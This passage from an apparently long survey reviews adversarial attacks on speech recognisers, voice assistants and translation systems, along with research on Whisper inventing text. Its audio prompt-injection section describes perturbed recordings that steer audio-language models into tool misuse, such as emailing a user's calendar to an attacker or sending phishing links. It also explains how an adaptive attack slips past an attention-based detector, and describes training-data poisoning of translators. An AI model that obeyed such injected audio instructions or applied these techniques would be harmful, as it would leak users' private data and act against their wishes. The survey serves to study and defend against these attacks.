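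For each short stretch of the recording, they calculated a masking threshold $\theta_x(k)$, the level below which a listener should not notice an added sound at frequency $k$. They then added a penalty to the usual loss for the part of the perturbation above the threshold. If $p_\delta(k)$ is the perturbation's level and there are $K$ frequencies, the penalty is

$$\ell_\theta = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} \max\{p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\, 0\}$$

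If the threshold at some frequency is 40 decibels, a perturbation of 35 decibels adds nothing to the penalty and one of 46 adds 6. Qin and colleagues first found a small perturbation that produced the target sentence, then removed the limit on its peak and used the penalty to move its energy below the threshold. The final perturbation could be larger than the first and still be harder to hear. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) applied the same principle to Kaldi, an older kind of recogniser that is only partly a neural network.

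Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a speech recognition system with an encoder and a decoder, using 1,000 altered audiobook recordings. Lingvo transcribed every one as exactly the sentence the attackers had chosen. It transcribed only 58.6 percent of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

They then tested the recordings on 80 people recruited online, and excluded three who failed simple control questions. Listeners reported noise in 23 percent of the new adversarial recordings and 19 percent of the clean ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They reported noise in 66 percent of recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's method, so those perturbations were often audible despite their low average level. When listeners could compare a new adversarial recording directly with the original, which a victim could rarely do, they picked the original 66 percent of the time,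 compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The nearly inaudible recordings failed completely in simulated rooms with echoes. Qin and colleagues made a more robust version by averaging the loss over many such rooms, as Athalye and colleagues had done for angles and lighting. It succeeded about half the time, but listeners heard noise in 83 percent of the recordings, compared with 6 percent of the clean ones. Even this version did not fully work through a real loudspeaker.

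### From the loudspeaker to a commercial assistant

Loudspeakers and microphones reproduce some frequencies better than others, and walls add echoes. *Metamorph* (Chen, Shangguan and colleagues, 2020) traces much of the resulting distortion to the devices. An attacker usually can't measure the victim's microphone, so they must find a perturbation that works on many microphones.

Yakura and Sakuma managed this for short phrases in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018). According to Qin and colleagues, the method worked well for phrases of two or three words but had not been shown to work for whole sentences, and in one case the perturbation was louder than the original audio. Yakura and Sakuma played each of six successful examples to 25 people. For five of the six, only one or two listeners could pick the hidden phrase from a list, though more noticed that the audio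 sounded odd. Many voice commands have only two or three words, so a method limited to short phrases could still be useful to an attacker.

These attacks targeted research models. To see what works on products, Wang, Yan and colleagues tested several published attacks on three cloud transcription services, from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and on five assistants: Siri, Google Home, Amazon Echo, Bixby and Cortana. The services received files, while the assistants heard the sound from a loudspeaker. Each attack had ten attempts per product, which gives these totals:

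| Attack | Files sent to three services | Sound played to five assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Commands distorted into noise, from *Hidden Voice Commands* | 28 of 30 | 4 of 50 |
| Perturbation computed on DeepSpeech | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Commands hidden in music, from *Devil's Whisper* | 22 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Short burst of sound added to speech (SpecPatch) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Altered rhythm and intonation (SMACK) | 9 of 30 | 8 of 50 |

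The four attacks other than the distorted commands succeeded in only 8 of 200 attempts on the assistants, and all 8 successes used SMACK. SMACK changes how a sentence is spoken instead of adding noise, so a person nearby hears a normal sentence. However, it can produce only transcripts that sound similar to the original, which limits what the attacker can make the assistant do.

Ten failed attempts can't rule out an attack that works occasionally, since one with a 26 percent success rate would fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. But they do show that these attacks don't work on these assistants at anything close to the near-perfect rates reported in the research literature.

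Wang and colleagues suggest that the assistants' own processing removes the perturbation. In one test, they mixed an ordinary spoken command into the same music at the same strength as the perturbation from *Devil's Whisper*. The devices recognised every command, so the music was not simply drowning out the perturbation. Some assistants also ignore commands in noisy surroundings, which makes strong perturbations less useful. In fairly strong background noise, Siri responded to 20 percent of genuine wake words and Bixby to none.

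A newer result appears to contradict the survey. *Hearing Without Noticing?* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports a 100 percent success rate through a loudspeaker on Gemini, Alexa and ByteDance's assistant Doubao. The method, which does not need the assistants' weights, first chooses music that is likely to mask the command. Dense electronic music, for example, hides more than soft piano. The method then keeps the perturbation acoustically close to the spoken command and smooths out sudden peaks, which would attract a listener's attention.

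*Hearing Without Noticing?* reports a study of 200 people in which 55.6 percent took the physical adversarial examples for harmless audio. Only 10.37 percent detected speech, compared with over 43 percent for earlier methods. Nearly half noticed something, although Qin and colleagues found that some listeners also hear faults in clean recordings. Many people may notice that the music sounds odd without suspecting that it contains a command.

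An older attack called KENKU also reached 100 percent in the same test, so the new attack's main advance is in concealment. Occam, another older attack, reached 77.78 percent, which is what 7 successes in 9 attempts would give. If the new attack was also tried nine times, it could have a true success rate of only 72 percent and still succeed every time in about one test in twenty. Xu and colleagues do not give the number of attempts, the commands or the distances in their conference slides. A short command played from 30 centimetres would be a much easier test than a long one played from across a living room.

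The two findings can both be correct. Wang and colleagues did not test KENKU, Occam or the new method, and the assistants have changed since 2023. Their check with spoken commands in music also suggests why the new attack might work. Assistants filtered out an artificial perturbation but recognised real speech at the same strength, so a perturbation that closely resembles speech could also get through. Such an attack is closer to playing a command under loud music, so its usefulness depends largely on whether people notice it.

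Independent replication would help to settle the question. Two members of the ICML team, Yue Zhao and Kai Chen, also worked on *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020). Three years later, Wang and colleagues could not get that attack to work on any of the five assistants. Updates to the assistants may have stopped it, but attackers using the new method would face the same problem.

Studies also differ in what they ask listeners. In *PhantomSound* (2023), 20 volunteers listened to attack sounds at several distances. Fewer than half called the sounds abnormal at close range, and 10 percent did at 2 metres. Yet Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, describes attacks through loudspeakers as typically detectable by human hearing. People can hear most of these sounds but may dismiss them as normal noise, especially if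 they aren't paying attention.

### Recordings that give orders

An attacker can deliver hidden commands without a loudspeaker if the victim gives the assistant an audio file that contains them. People now ask assistants to summarise meetings, transcribe interviews and identify songs, and the attacker may have made or altered the recording. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on such assistants called AudioHijack. It targets audio-language models, which take in sound and text together and can answer questions about a recording, hold a conversation or use software tools.

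One attack combines an adversarial perturbation with prompt injection. The attacker searches for a perturbation to a recording, such as one of a meeting, that makes the model begin its answer with chosen text, such as a request to download a file. The recording doesn't need to contain an audible instruction. The model may then continue as if the user had made the request, and call the software tool that carries it out.

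The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so Chen and colleagues optimised each recording over 100 different user requests and tested it on 100 others. A language model's attention weights determine how much each part of the input influences the next word. The optimisation also favoured audio perturbations that shifted this weight from the user's request to the recording. They shaped the perturbation like the echo of a room, which sounds more natural than added hiss.

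The tests covered 13 models with publicly available weights. The attacks tried to make a model claim that it could not hear, refuse a request, give false information, deliver a phishing link, adopt a false persona or misuse a tool. Average success rates ranged from 79 to 96 percent, depending on the kind of attack. But attacks on SpeechGPT, an older model that represents sound with only 1,000 different tokens, succeeded in just 15 to 42 percent of attempts. Its small set of tokens probably leaves the attacker fewer ways to change the input.

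The evidence about unauthorised actions comes from only three of the 13 models, because the others could not use tools. Those three could search the web, download a file, read a calendar and send email. In the most complex attack, the model had to read the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker. Ultravox did so in 95 percent of attempts, Phi-4-Multimodal in 83 percent and Voxtral-Mini in 59 percent.

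Chen and colleagues then sent adversarial recordings to three commercial voice agents, two from Mistral AI and one on Microsoft Azure. The agents misused a tool in 41 to 65 percent of attempts. The researchers did not have the agents' exact settings, but they had the weights of closely related models. They used only recordings that had already worked on those models, so the success rate for a new recording would be lower. The lowest rate, 41 percent, came from a Mistral agent that has the same audio encoder as the model used for the search but a different language model. On that agent, the attack delivered a phishing link in only 14 percent of attempts, perhaps because a link has to be exactly right. These results are little evidence of how well the attack would work on assistants whose makers publish no related model.

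Longer recordings are also harder to attack. One attack aimed to make a model reply that it could not hear. Altering 15 seconds of audio succeeded in 97 percent of attempts on one-minute clips, but in only 58 percent on ten-minute clips. Altering 30 seconds raised the success rate on ten-minute clips to 89 percent. An attacker who controls one speaker's audio in a long meeting could probably alter that much.

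CyberInsider's headline *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* is misleading, because the perturbation is in the audible range and resembles an echo, unlike ultrasound. Chen and colleagues assessed sound quality with automatic measures rather than listeners, and compared each altered recording with a version of the original that already had an echo. A good score therefore shows that the altered recording resembles one made in an echoing room, but someone who knows the original might still notice the change.

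Most of the detection methods tested worked poorly. Warning the model about injected instructions generally lowered the attacks' success rate by less than 7 percentage points. Asking it to check whether its answer matched the user's request caught 28 percent of attacks and raised false alarms on 4 percent of normal recordings. This check rarely caught attacks that made the model wrongly refuse a request or claim to hear nothing, because such answers look harmless.

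The best detector checked the attention weights for an unusual shift from the user's request to the recording. It caught 93 percent of attacks, and 98 percent of its alarms were correct. Chen and colleagues then assumed that the attacker knew about the detector and shifted less of the model's attention to the recording. The detector caught only 69 percent of these attacks, and 90 percent of its alarms were correct. The change lowered the attack's success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

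The defender is worse off against the adapted attack, even if it works somewhat less often. Suppose the original attack works 90 percent of the time and the adapted one 80 percent, and detection doesn't depend on whether an attack works. With 7 percent of original attempts and 31 percent of adapted ones escaping detection, the share that both work and escape detection rises from about 6 percent (0.90 × 0.07) to about 25 percent (0.80 × 0.31).

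False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. If half the test recordings were attacks, the original detector's figures imply false alarms on about 1.9 percent of normal recordings. Among a million recordings with 100 attacks, it would catch 93 and raise about 19,000 false alarms. Blocking every flagged recording would annoy many users, but an operator could require approval after an alarm before the assistant sends or downloads anything.

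### What the assistant may do without asking

The harm from a hidden command depends on which actions the assistant may take without the user's approval. A successful attack is a nuisance if the assistant can only play music and set timers, but if it can read a calendar and send email, the attack can expose private information, which the user can't undo.

In tests of the AudioHijack attack, Voxtral-Mini misused a single tool in 89 to 96 percent of attempts. The rate fell to 59 percent when it had to email the calendar, mainly because it often prompted the user to confirm before sending. If the surrounding software required confirmation, this safeguard would not depend on the model's own behaviour.

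Older assistants limit some actions in other ways. According to Wang and colleagues, anyone can wake Alexa, but Alexa checks the speaker's voice for some sensitive requests, such as email or purchases. A smart speaker also usually answers aloud, so a person at home may hear it say that it is opening the garage. An agent that processes a recording in the background may give no such sign, and its user may discover an email it sent only by looking in the sent folder.

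## Transcripts with wrong, missing or invented words

An error in a transcript may go unnoticed for years. By the time a doctor doubts a sentence in an old note, the software may have deleted the recording needed to check it. Much of the research on such errors concerns Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 with public weights. According to Fortune (2024), people downloaded one version more than 4.2 million times in a month. Developers trained some other recognisers, such as Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, so these recognisers can inherit its mistakes (*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, 2026).

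### How Whisper writes a transcript

Whisper has an encoder and a decoder, like a translation network. The decoder starts from special tokens that mark the start of the transcript, the language and the task, which is either transcription or translation into English. In the simplest version, described by Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, it then outputs the most likely next token at each step, given the audio $x$ and the text so far:

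$$y_m = \arg\max_y P(y \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{m-1})$$

One of the possible tokens marks the end of the text, and the transcript stops when the decoder outputs it.

Suppose a patient says "I have no chest pain". If the decoder gives "new" a higher probability than "no" after "I have", the transcript reads "I have new chest pain". If the end token has the highest probability at the first step, the transcript is empty, even if the patient spoke clearly.

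The third fault occurs when the decoder keeps writing after the speech ends. Suppose that after "pain" the end token has a probability of 0.40 and the word "and" has 0.45. The decoder writes "and" and must then continue the sentence. The silent audio gives little evidence about the next word, so the decoder chooses mostly by which words usually follow such text. It may add a symptom that the patient never mentioned.

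### Wrong words from a faint perturbation

In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) attacked nine Whisper models, from tiny (39 million parameters) to large (1.55 billion). They had access to the models' weights and fed the altered audio files directly into the models.

Whisper copes well with ordinary noise. White noise as strong as the speech itself raised the large model's word error rate from 1.6 percent on clean recordings to 32.6 percent. A calculated perturbation 40 decibels below the speech, or 1 percent of its amplitude, raised the rate slightly more, to 34.1 percent. With perturbations 35 decibels below the speech, rates ranged from 45 percent for the large model to 103 percent for the multilingual tiny one. The rate can exceed 100 percent because inserted words count as errors.

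Making Whisper output a chosen sentence was harder. The first token was the hardest to change, so Olivier and Raj doubled its weight in the loss. They tried 17 recordings on each model, and the attack produced the exact target for 53 to 100 percent of them, depending on the model. They summarize the perturbations as 35 to 45 decibels below the speech, but the larger multilingual models needed louder ones. For the large model, the average was about 27 decibels below the speech, or nearly 5 percent of its amplitude.

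The multilingual models are also vulnerable because they detect the language before they transcribe. Olivier and Raj changed the language that Whisper's medium model detected, using a perturbation only 0.6 percent as strong as the speech. The word error rate rose above 100 percent for Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in Whisper's training data, and the effect was smaller for English and Italian. This attack would therefore harm speakers of less common languages most.

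All of these attacks need repeated steps. In *Decoding Deception*, Aravindhan, Govindarajulu and Shah (2025) used a single gradient step on the audio's acoustic features. The resulting change, about 35 decibels below the original, raised the tiny model's word error rate only from 5.60 to 5.66 percent.

### A sound that stops the transcript

Raina and colleagues attacked the end token. They looked for one short sound $\tilde{x}$ that an attacker could place before any recording to make the decoder stop immediately. Over a set of training recordings $x^{(j)}$, they maximised

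$$\prod_j P(y_1 = \text{end} \mid \tilde{x} \oplus x^{(j)})$$

where $\oplus$ joins the two pieces of audio. The resulting sound lasts 0.64 seconds and probably resembles static to a listener. The attacker can compute it in advance, since it doesn't depend on what the speaker will say.

Researchers computed a separate sound for each of eight speech recognition models, from tiny to medium, and tested it on 2,939 new recordings of people reading aloud. Each sound made its model produce an empty transcript for 97.8 to 99.7 percent of the recordings, while random sounds had no such effect. The sounds also worked on more than 92 percent of recordings from TED talks, BBC broadcasts and a collection of volunteers' voices. When the medium model translated speech instead of transcribing it, the success rate fell to between 10 and 51 percent, depending on the language.

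The attack's few failures may be more troublesome for a record than its successes, because an empty transcript is easy to notice, but a reader may take a shortened one for the whole conversation. On the medium model, the recordings that still produced text were long. Their transcripts averaged 43 words before the attack and 25 afterwards, and nearly all the errors were missing words.

Raina and colleagues worry that people could use the sound to get hate speech past automatic moderation, which often checks a transcript instead of the audio. An uploader would have to know which model the platform uses, because a sound made for one Whisper model is unlikely to work on another. The researchers did not test the large Whisper model.

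### Changing the speech itself

A newer attack, described in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), transfers better between models. It uses one network to turn the speech into features that describe its sounds, changes those features slightly, and uses a second network to turn the result back into speech. Different recognisers rely on similar features of speech, so changing them is more likely to affect all the recognisers than adding noise to individual air-pressure readings in the recording.

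The attack was computed only on Whisper-small, and the same audio was then tested on other models. The word error rate was 53 percent on Whisper-large, about 40 percent on HuBERT and 42 percent on Wav2Vec2; the last two have a different design from Whisper. On average, the attack raised the word error rate on other models by 26.6 percentage points more than the strongest earlier method. But on Whisper-small itself, without defences, the muting sound did more damage, with a word error rate of 99.5 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for this attack.

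Ten volunteers could still understand the altered speech, transcribing it with a word error rate of only 5.5 percent. In a small test through a loudspeaker and smartphones, the recogniser's word error rate was 78 percent for altered speech, compared with 7 percent for unaltered speech. An attacker can't choose which wrong words appear, so the attack is better suited to spoiling a record than to forging one. Liao and colleagues did not test commercial services.

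### Sentences nobody spoke

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper invents text when nobody attacks it. They used nearly 40 hours of recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about ten seconds and sent each one to OpenAI's online Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023.

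The text that Whisper invents usually changes from one run to the next. When one speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, the first transcript added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added one about egg wash. Koenecke and colleagues therefore looked for segments whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than a human transcript, then checked them by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4 percent. The true share may be higher, because this method misses any sentence that Whisper invented identically both times.

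Across both runs, 312 transcripts contained invented text. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38 percent of these harmful, so about one in 220 of all the transcripts contained harmful invented text. Of the 312, about 19 percent contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13 percent contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions, and 8 percent imitated an authority, for example by thanking viewers or giving a web address. In one case, the speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and the transcript added that he had killed people. These figures are based on what the text said and do not count people who were harmed.

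Whisper invented text in 1.7 percent of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2 percent of those from the control group. The gap remained when the researchers compared people of similar age, gender, education and other characteristics. Pauses are a likely reason but can't be the whole explanation. In the audio from speakers with aphasia, 41 percent contained no detectable voice, compared with 15 percent for the control group. But among speakers with aphasia, segments with invented text had only slightly more silence than the rest, 42.4 percent compared with 40.6.

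In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments. Random variation can't explain such a large drop, because Whisper had invented text in 83 percent of the earlier runs on these segments. Nine of the 12 came from people with aphasia. The researchers also reran 250 randomly chosen segments and found one new case. That sample is too small to show that new cases had become rarer, since one in 250 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 percent.

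"Careless Whisper" tested services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies on 187 audio segments for which OpenAI's Whisper had invented text. It found no comparable inventions and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But because the segments were chosen for Whisper's failures, the comparison would not reveal whether another recogniser invents text on different segments.

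Later evidence suggests the problem is wider. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, tested recognisers on noise recordings for which the correct transcript is empty. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25 percent of the files, and Funasr-ASR did so for 29 percent. The paper's own model did so for 4.5 percent, but its developers also built the test.

Whisper also invents words when a recording contains no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3 percent of clips without speech, often stock phrases from subtitles. Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9 percent for the same model on another set of clips in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden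 Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). The two figures differ so much that neither can be taken as a general rate for silence or noise. The 2025 paper compares these sounds to "accidental" adversarial examples, because ordinary noise triggers the failure without being designed to.

Aparin and colleagues lowered the rate of invented text from 86.9 percent to 27.3 percent by adjusting the encoder's internal values, with slightly more errors on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of over 80 percent on non-speech audio without loss of accuracy on speech. Neither study directly measured sentences invented during pauses in real conversations, which matter most in interviews and medical visits.

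### Clinics, courts and job interviews

In October 2024, the Associated Press article *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reported that hospitals were using tools built on Whisper. Burke and Schellmann interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers who described invented text in Whisper's transcripts. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

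A University of Michigan researcher found invented text in 80 percent of the transcripts he inspected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Concerns about medical note-taking tool raised after researcher discovers it invents things*. Koenecke and colleagues found a rate of about 1 percent, but they counted ten-second segments rather than whole transcripts. A 20-minute recording contains 120 such segments. If each has an independent 1.2 percent chance of being transcribed with invented text, the average for a single run in *Careless Whisper*, about three quarters of the transcripts of such recordings will contain some.

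Nabla, the company behind the hospital tool in the report, estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical conversations. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems used it, according to The Verge's *Hospitals use a transcription tool powered by a hallucination-prone OpenAI model*. Nabla said it knew that Whisper could invent text and was addressing the problem. It also told the Associated Press that its tool deleted the original audio for data safety reasons. Deleting the audio protects patients if someone breaks into the company's systems, but it also removes the only direct evidence of what they said, so nobody can later check a note against the recording.

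The reported figures show that the tools are widely used, but not how many notes contained invented text or whether any patient was harmed. Two years later, Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026) argued in *Perspective* that medical scribes, now used in millions of visits, need systematic audits similar to the monitoring of medical products after they go on sale. They warned that the risks are greater for some patients, including those with speech disorders or psychiatric illnesses, but did not give an error rate for current tools.

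Such an audit would have to compare the finished note with the audio, because the recogniser may add a sentence nobody spoke, or the language model that drafts the note may misstate a correct transcript. This would require keeping at least a sample of recordings, with the patients' consent. The audit would also have to be repeated regularly, since the 2023 figures for Whisper changed within eight months. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) also call for auditing practices better suited to rapidly changing systems, and for the affected communities to take part.

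The evidence from law and employment is weaker because the harms described are plausible but not documented. Koenecke and colleagues' 2024 paper describes how invented violence in the transcript of a trial or a prison phone call could count against a defendant, and how software that scores transcribed job interviews could reject an applicant for words they never said. A court that keeps the recording can settle a dispute by playing it, but a rejected applicant may not know there is a transcript to dispute.

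Olivier and Raj's faint perturbation caused a word error rate of 45 percent on the large model, which they consider unsatisfactory for captions. This is a laboratory result, not a measurement of captions that people used.

### Protecting a conversation from transcription

A speaker can use the same methods to stop an eavesdropper from transcribing a call. Software can search thousands of intercepted conversations for a name or topic in far less time than people would need to listen to them. In *Whispering Under the Eaves*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) present AudioShield, which alters speech before it leaves the speaker's device. The altered speech is meant to stay clear to the other person on the call while preventing a speech recogniser from transcribing it correctly.

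AudioShield resembles the attack by Liao and colleagues. AudioShield turns speech into a compact internal representation, adds a perturbation prepared in advance, and turns the result back into sound. Jin and colleagues computed the perturbation on DeepSpeech2, an older open recogniser, because a speaker can't know which recogniser an eavesdropper uses.

The researchers tested the attack on 2,000 short recordings and counted a success when at least half of the characters in the transcript were wrong. The success rates were 91 percent on Google's service, 78 percent on Amazon's, 80 percent on iFlytek's, 81 percent on Alibaba's and 85 percent on Whisper large-v3. These are some of the best results for untargeted transfer to commercial services, but they all come from perturbations based on one phrase, "open the door". When the researchers tried ten phrases on iFlytek's service, the average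 success rate was 71 percent and the lowest was 56 percent.

AudioShield makes speech sound noticeably worse. Forty-nine listeners rated the quality of the protected speech at 2.9 out of 5 on average, while none of the three older methods in the comparison scored above 1.6. AudioShield also delays speech by about 0.4 seconds, enough to make people on a call interrupt each other. In a live test with ten recordings and four commercial services, it succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts.

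AudioShield can count as successful even when up to half of a transcript's characters are correct, so the transcript may still reveal a name or an address. An eavesdropper can also listen to a suspicious call themselves, or store it and try a better recogniser later. Smoothing the audio or removing its high frequencies did little to restore the transcripts in the researchers' tests, but those tests can't cover future recognisers. AudioShield is therefore more useful against mass searches than against someone interested in a particular speaker. It would also disrupt automatic captions for a deaf person on the same call, because it can't distinguish the captioning software from an eavesdropper's recogniser.

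## How translation systems are made to mistranslate

An attack on a translation system succeeds if the altered source text keeps its original meaning but the translation loses it. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) built this condition into a test in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* because most earlier work had ignored it.

Suppose a system is translating the German sentence "Der Arzt hat die Operation abgesagt", which means "The doctor has cancelled the operation". An attacker swaps two letters in the last word, making it "abgesgat". A German reader sees a typing error and still understands the sentence. If the system now produces "The doctor has agreed to the operation", the attack has succeeded. If the attacker instead replaces "abgesagt" with "zugesagt", which means "agreed to", the same English sentence is a correct translation.

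The test by Michel and colleagues compares two losses. The first score, $s_{\text{src}}$, measures how similar the altered source text is to the original, from 0 to 1. The second is the relative drop in the quality of the translation:

$$d_{\text{tgt}} = \frac{s(y, y_M) - s(y, \hat{y}_M)}{s(y, y_M)}$$

Here $y$ is a human translation, $y_M$ is the system's translation of the original text, $\hat{y}_M$ is its translation of the altered text, and $s$ measures similarity. If the translation doesn't get worse, the drop counts as zero. An attack succeeds if $s_{\text{src}} + d_{\text{tgt}}$ is more than 1, which means the translation lost more than the source did.

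Suppose an attack lowers the translation's similarity to the human translation from 0.60 to 0.45, a relative drop of 0.25. If the altered source has a similarity of 0.88 to the original, adding the relative drop gives 1.13, and the attack counts as a success. If the source similarity is only 0.70, the total is 0.95, and the attack doesn't count because the attacker has mostly just written a different sentence.

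Michel and colleagues applied this test to research models that translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. They used gradients to choose which words to change, and compared three rules for the changes. One allowed any replacement word, one allowed only the ten words closest to the original in the model's internal representation, and one allowed only swapped letters. They measured similarity with chrF, a score that compares short runs of characters.

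Free replacement did the most damage to the translations, lowering their scores by 24 to 27 percent, compared with 17 to 25 percent for swapped letters. But it also changed the source much more. When the two scores are added for each of the 12 combinations of language and model, swapped letters passed the test every time, with totals between 1.03 and 1.10. Free replacement passed only once, and barely, and replacement with similar words never passed. Ranking the attacks only by the damage to the translation would have put them in the wrong order.

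Because chrF compares characters, it would treat a reversal between "abgesagt" and "zugesagt", which share six letters, as a small change. It also favours attacks that only rearrange letters. Michel and colleagues found that chrF agreed with human judgments better than BLEU did, but they still regard human ratings as the best measure of whether a sentence has kept its meaning.

### Spelling mistakes

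Misspelt text can ruin a translation even if nobody has chosen the mistakes to fool a particular model. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) swapped two neighbouring letters in every word of at least four letters, leaving the first and last letters in place. On German text, the BLEU score of Nematus, a widely used translation toolkit, fell from 34.2 to 3.4. When they replaced one letter in every word with one from a neighbouring key, the score fell to 0.6. A model that read text one character at a time scored slightly higher on the misspelt text, but it still fell from 30.0 to 5.7 with swapped letters and to 3.0 with keyboard errors.

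People handle scrambled text far better than translation systems do. A German speaker easily translated a passage that Belinkov and Bisk had filled with thoroughly scrambled words. Nematus, a translation system, left most of the same passage in scrambled German.

They also collected real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories and essays by language learners, then replaced each word with one of its misspellings wherever they had one. When they tested Google Translate on this text too, its BLEU score fell from 43.3 to 16.7 for French and from 38.7 to 18.6 for German. Running Google's own spell-checker first and accepting its top suggestion raised the scores to 21.4 and 25.0. For Czech, where one misspelling can have many possible corrections, the spell-checker slightly lowered the score, from 12.3 to 11.2.

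The errors replaced up to half of the words, far more than in most real messages, so the results are weak evidence of how the systems would handle an email with two typing errors. They are also more relevant to accidents than to attacks, because every system received the same errors.

Training on misspelt text helped these older models, though unevenly. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), a model trained on random letter errors regained 50 percent of the BLEU points it had lost to real mistakes in German, but only 20 percent in Czech. The training made no significant difference on MTNT, a collection of informal online text, which differs from ordinary prose in more than its spelling.

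### Forcing a chosen word

A targeted attack on a translation system usually tries to put a particular word or phrase into the output. *Seq2Sick* (2018) did this with a gradient search on research models. The search adjusts the lists of numbers that represent the input words, then moves each list to that of the nearest real word. A penalty keeps most of the sentence unchanged. The method had high success rates at inserting chosen keywords after changing fewer than three input words.

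This result is weaker than it sounds because, as Michel and colleagues point out, the keyword attacks of that time did not explicitly check whether the source kept its meaning. An attack can most easily make "police" appear in a translation by putting the word for police into the source, and a system that then outputs "police" is working properly.

Attacks that preserve the source text's meaning have had less success on larger models. *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested gradient-based and other attacks on Marian, an open translation system, and mBART-50, a multilingual model. None achieved a high success rate. The paper attributes this to the models' design and the enormous amount of text used to train them. A few failed attacks can't prove the title's claim, because someone may find a better attack, but the results suggest that some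 weaknesses of small research models don't carry over to larger ones.

### Copying a commercial translator

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) sent ordinary sentences to commercial translation services and trained their own models to reproduce the translations (*Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*). The copies came within 0.6 BLEU points of three commercial systems.

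Researchers trained copies of translation services on the services' own output. They then ran gradient attacks on the copies and submitted the successful sentences to the real services. Some of the sentences worked there too, causing mistranslations, missing content and vulgar output. A translation service is easier to copy than many other products because its translations are the training data a copy needs.

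A copy with a high BLEU score can still make different mistakes from the original, because the two systems can agree on almost all ordinary sentences and differ on the unusual ones that an attacker wants. The attacker therefore has to try each sentence on the real service to find out whether it works.

### Characters that look the same

An attacker can change a text without changing how it looks. A computer stores every character as a code number, and characters with different codes can look identical on screen, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". Other characters take up no space, and special codes can reverse the displayed order of letters or hide them.

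These changes disrupt the step in which software splits a sentence into tokens. If a familiar word contains a hidden character, the software may split it into rare fragments or mark part of it as unknown. The translation network then receives tokens that rarely appeared together in its training data, even though the word looks normal to a reader.

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested hidden changes to input text in *Bad Characters*. One change significantly worsened the output of vulnerable models, and three made most of them practically useless. The attacks worked without access to the weights, on commercial services from Microsoft and Google as well as on open models.

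Invisible and look-alike characters make nearly ideal adversarial examples by Michel and colleagues' definition, since the text looks the same to the reader and so must mean the same. They are also easier to stop than misspellings. A service can remove invisible characters and replace look-alikes before translation, though it needs some care with languages that use these characters legitimately. The altered characters survive copying and pasting between programs that preserve character codes, but not printing, retyping or photographing the page.

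### Planting translations in the training data

Someone who can add text to a model's training data can plant a mistranslation before anyone uses the model. Developers collect many of their training examples from websites that publish the same page in two languages. An attacker could put up pages in which the translation of a name always includes an insult, and wait for a developer's software to collect them. Users would later trigger the mistranslation by entering ordinary sentences that contain the name.

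*A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports success rates above 50 percent for this method on systems trained with tens of millions of sentence pairs, even when planted examples made up as little as 0.006 percent of the data.

Even so small a share can outnumber the genuine examples of a rare name. In a collection of 30 million sentence pairs, 0.006 percent is 1,800. If only 300 genuine pairs contain the name, the planted pairs outnumber them six to one. A common word such as "water" would be much harder to attack, because it may occur in hundreds of thousands of genuine pairs.

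Unlike the other attacks, poisoning doesn't require the attacker to control the text that the victim translates, so checking that text for odd spelling or hidden characters can't reveal the attack. But the attacker can't be sure that a developer will collect the planted pages, or keep them after filtering.

The experiments in this section all used systems that are now at least three years old. Some services have since replaced them with general language models, which are trained on far more varied text and can often work out a misspelt word from its context. The attacks' old success rates are therefore poor estimates for current products. But general models are also open to prompt injection, which none of these attacks used.

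### Questions that get answered

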